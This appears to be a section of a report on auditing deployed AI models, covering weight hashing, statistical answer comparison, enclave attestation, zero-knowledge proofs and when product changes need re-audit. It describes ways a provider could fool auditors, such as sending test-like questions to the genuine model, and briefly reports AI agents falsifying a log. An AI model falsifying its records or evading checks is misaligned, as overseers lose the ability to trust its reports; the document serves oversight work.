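Comparing hashes is the easiest check. Before the audit, the developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, which reveals nothing useful about them. An auditor with a copy of the weights can compute the hash again and confirm that it matches. But the developer could publish the hash of a well-behaved model, give that model to the auditor and serve a different one to customers.

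Remote customers can't detect whether the developer has replaced the audited model with another, because computing a model's hash requires the whole file, which may be hundreds of gigabytes, and they receive only text. The developer could attach the hash to every answer, but a dishonest developer could attach the same hash to another model's answers. Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and lets customers request old versions by that hash. Abraham and Bucknall found no stronger link between a name and a fixed version than this, but customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version they requested.

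Auditors inside the company could check more reliably by picking servers at random and hashing the weights in use, much as inspectors do on a casino floor. If 5% of the servers ran other weights, checking 60 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditors would need a complete list of servers and their own software to compute the hashes.

A mismatch can also have a harmless cause. Developers often serve a quantised version of a model, with its weights rounded to fewer bits to save memory. A weight of 0.0137 might become 0.014. The two versions may behave almost alike, but their hashes are completely different, so the auditor has to hash every version in use or watch the developer convert the audited one. Auditors who test a version that doesn't refuse requests have a similar problem. Customers never use that version, so the auditors would need to see how the developer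 made it from the public model.

### Comparing the answers

Outsiders can put the same questions to the public service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the answers. If they have no copy, they can compare the service's answers with ones they saved during the audit. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test that measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets.

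Suppose the tester asks both the trusted copy and the service to name a colour. The trusted copy answers "blue" 80% of the time and "green" 20% of the time, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the service match with probability 0.5, as does an answer from the trusted copy paired with one from the service. The distance between the groups is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if the trusted copy and the service gave each answer at the same rate. To check whether chance could explain the distance, the tester shuffles the answers between the groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart. For longer answers, the test counts the positions at which two texts have the same token or character.

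With about ten answers to each of 25 questions, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. Liang co-founded Together AI, which passed every test, but the researchers say they did not share the work with any of the companies tested before publication.

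A service can make detection harder by using the cheaper model only some of the time. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the same test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a quantised version. They also trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantised versions, but the classifiers were right only about half the time.

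Newer tests have improved on this. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimated that about 72 requests would expose a service that used a four-bit version of one small model for 10% of its answers. The test worked only with questions that allowed varied answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) also looked for 10% substitution, using 26 honest commercial services for comparison. In 13 of 16 settings it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time, and it wrongly flagged each honest service in at most 6.9% of tests. At a 6.9% error rate, a weekly check could wrongly flag an honest company three or four times a year.

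Some unofficial resellers appear to substitute models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested 24 model offerings from three such services. In 11 of them, the style of the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. For example, some requests for GPT-5 got answers that resembled those of a small open model. In tests on known models, this style matching wrongly flagged a service that was using the advertised model 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. These results don't show that leading developers swap their own models, and a service that passes the test could start substituting models the next day.

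A dishonest service could also recognise unusual test questions and send them to the genuine model while answering other questions with a substitute, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in fairness audits, a company that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. This gives auditors another reason to keep their reference data private. They should also send ordinary-looking questions from ordinary accounts. They may need permission, because six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample had terms that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it.

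### Why honest copies give different answers

A simpler test would be to turn off the randomness, so that the model always picks its most likely token, and check whether the answers are identical. Cai and colleagues tried this with two open models. Across 100 questions, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

Identical requests can produce different answers, mainly because of rounding, which also prevents a laboratory from rebuilding a model exactly. A chip handles many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. The differences are tiny, but if "Austin" scores 9.0001 and "Houston" scores 9.0000, they can decide the next token and change everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical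 requests with the randomness off produced 80 different answers.

Karvonen and colleagues proposed a test that allows small disagreements and measures their size. When a model picks tokens at random, the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. An auditor who has the seed and the weights can work out which token the model should have chosen at each position. More than 98% of the tokens normally match. Where they don't, the test measures how far the service's token scored below the expected one. A gap of 0.01 probably comes from rounding, while a gap of 3 suggests a different model. Averaging the gaps over 300 tokens almost perfectly distinguished a model from its four-bit version, though smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect.

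A variant that compares compressed activations needed only two tokens to detect the four-bit version. But it does not check how the service chose its tokens, so a dishonest service could write any answer, run that text through the genuine model and submit the resulting activations.

Auditors also have to decide how much variation in a model's results to accept. For one model, switching between two ordinary programs for running it changed the results about as much as storing some of its intermediate numbers less precisely.

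### Remote attestation

Remote customers can't hash a model's weights themselves, but a secure enclave can do it for them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that uses this method. The auditor and the developer first use remote attestation to check the enclave's software, which the hardware identifies by a hash. They then send in the test questions and the weights. The software hashes both, runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links those hashes to the score.

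When the model goes into service, another enclave loads the weights and stops if their hash does not match the published one. The customer's computer checks the enclave's signed statement before sending a question, and receives another statement with the answer. This gives the customer evidence that the audited weights produced the answer, without revealing the weights.

The prototype was expensive because it ran on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an AI chip without an enclave. Limited memory also forced the researchers to quantise a small Llama model to four bits. The quantised model scored 51% on a general-knowledge test, and the original scored 59%. Their procedure can prove that the quantised model came from the original, but not that the audit's results apply to both.

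AI chips with built-in enclaves slow models down much less. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the enclave cut tokens per second by 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured speed losses of only 1% to 3% on newer chips with carefully configured software, but 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and did not test security.

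Researchers have extracted enclaves' identifying keys, and anyone with such a key could sign false statements about any model. Each statement also covers only the server that signs it, so a developer could run the audited model for customers who check the statements and a cheaper one for everyone else. Apps would therefore need to check automatically.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics to show that a secret model produced an answer, so nobody has to trust an enclave. The commitments in Swiss Post's voting system show how this can work. Take again the part of a layer that multiplies two inputs by the secret weights 2 and 3 and adds the results. The developer publishes a commitment to each weight:

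A = g² · h^r and B = g³ · h^s

As before, *g* and *h* are public, while *r* and *s* are random and secret. For the inputs 10 and 1, the developer reports an output of 23. The auditor calculates A¹⁰ · B. The developer then reveals the single number 10*r* + *s*, and the auditor checks that g²³ · h^(10r + s) equals A¹⁰ · B. If the reported output were wrong, the developer would have no practical way to find a number that passed this check.

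Real systems also hide the intermediate results, because enough of them would reveal the weights. They also have to prove steps other than multiplication and addition, such as softmax, which took more than half of the proving time for the models of one to two billion weights in *zkLLMPoT* (2026). In *NanoZK* (2026), the developer commits to the activations between layers and proves each layer separately, so that many computers can share the work. The checker confirms that each layer's input matches the previous layer's output and that the commitment to the weights matches the announced model.

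The proofs are quick to check but take far too long to produce for every answer in a chat. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion weights and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. *zkLLMPoT* reports 131 seconds for a 512-token test on a model with 13 billion weights, though this covers only the main parts of the calculation.

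Auditors could instead demand proof that a few randomly chosen answers came from the audited model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the developer commits to the model in advance, and to the logits behind each answer when it gives that answer. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and then reveals its identity and asks for proof, when the developer can no longer change its commitments.

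Suppose a developer cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches only 1% of the false answers. Each request has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 chance of exposing the cheating, so 3,000 requests give about a 95% chance of catching it, as with the bank assistant's wrong fees. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as running the model normally, but so few answers needed one that the service slowed by no more than 1%.

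Guo and colleagues say their method needs no trusted hardware, but their prototype used an enclave on an ordinary processor to produce the proofs. They also assume the developer cheats on at least 10% of requests to save money. A developer with another motive might use a different model for only one customer or subject, and random checks would probably miss the substitution.

### A filter changes after the audit

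The bank's AI assistant, which can move customers' money, works with a small filter model. The filter scores each conversation from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that a scammer is directing the customer, and blocks any transfer if the score is above 0.5. The auditor tries 1,000 invented scams and the filter blocks 940. A month later, honest customers complain about blocked transfers, so the bank raises the limit to 0.8. The filter would now block only 700 of the same scams, even though neither model's weights have changed.

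| Check | If the bank swaps the model | If the bank raises the filter's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Detects it, if the auditor computes the hash on the live servers | Misses it |
| Attestation of the weights only | Detects it on servers that use enclaves | Misses it |
| Attestation of the whole system | Detects it on servers that use enclaves | Detects it, if the hashed files include the limit |
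| Zero-knowledge proof of the model's calculation | Detects it in the answers it covers | Misses it |
| Comparing ordinary answers | Probably detects a large change | Probably misses it |
| Repeating the scam test with new examples | May miss it | Probably detects it |

Comparing ordinary answers is a poor way to find this change because the new limit rarely affects them. If it affects one conversation in 2,000, an auditor who compares 500 has only about a 22% chance of including an affected one. Testing 100 new scams would work much better, since the filter should block about 94 under the old limit and about 70 under the new one.

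*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes the more direct solution of signed statements that cover the weights, the filters, the settings for choosing tokens and the program that runs the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to a system that scores grant applications, where the approved list includes the prompt and the scoring guide. A bank that rents its model would need the AI company to sign the statement covering the weights.

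A hash of the whole system would also change when someone corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt, so the auditor needs a record of what changed and why. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording the settings in use, who can change them and who approved the release. The server should write this record automatically to a log that neither staff nor AI agents can edit, because the agents at OpenAI falsified parts of their log.

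### When does a changed product need a new audit?

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but a product that changes every week will go through about 50 versions between audits. Auditors can't repeat a 20-day examination for each version, so they have to agree with the developer in advance which changes matter, as the FDA does in its change plans for AI devices.

Abraham and Bucknall suggest that the response should depend on the kind of change. A large shift in the model's abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller but measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation. A developer that changed a component such as the system prompt, a filter or a tool would have to disclose the change within a fixed time. Abraham and Bucknall don't set exact thresholds, and a developer could tune its product to the tests that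 trigger a review.

Under this scheme, the bank's new limit would require a full re-evaluation if the fixed safety tests included scams. Otherwise, it might require only disclosure. The bank would not know which applied without running the tests, so any change to a filter or safety instruction should trigger them automatically. New weights should trigger a broader set of tests. A new tool, such as one that sends money abroad, also needs testing even if the model stays the same, because the same mistake could now do more harm.

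Small changes can add up. If the bank can let the share of blocked scams fall by one percentage point a week without a new audit, that share could fall by 26 points in six months. Auditors should therefore compare each version with the last one they audited, as well as with the previous week's version.

For this comparison, people need to judge only the answers that differ between versions, because the update has not made identical answers worse. If the versions disagree on 40 of 1,000 questions, people need to review only those 40. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) builds on this idea and spreads one allowance for error across all of a product's updates. Without a shared allowance, 52 weekly checks with a 5% risk of error each could produce two or three mistakes a year.

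Between audits, an automatic monitor can look for changes that the developer has not reported. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes one that sends a one-token prompt and examines the probabilities for a one-token reply. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it requires the service to reveal those probabilities. For services that don't, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that uses only the first token of each answer. These monitors can alert an auditor to a change but can't explain it. Their short prompts would also be unlikely to set off the bank's scam filter.

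An audit should also expire after a fixed period even if the product has not changed, because scammers will keep looking for ways around the same filter.
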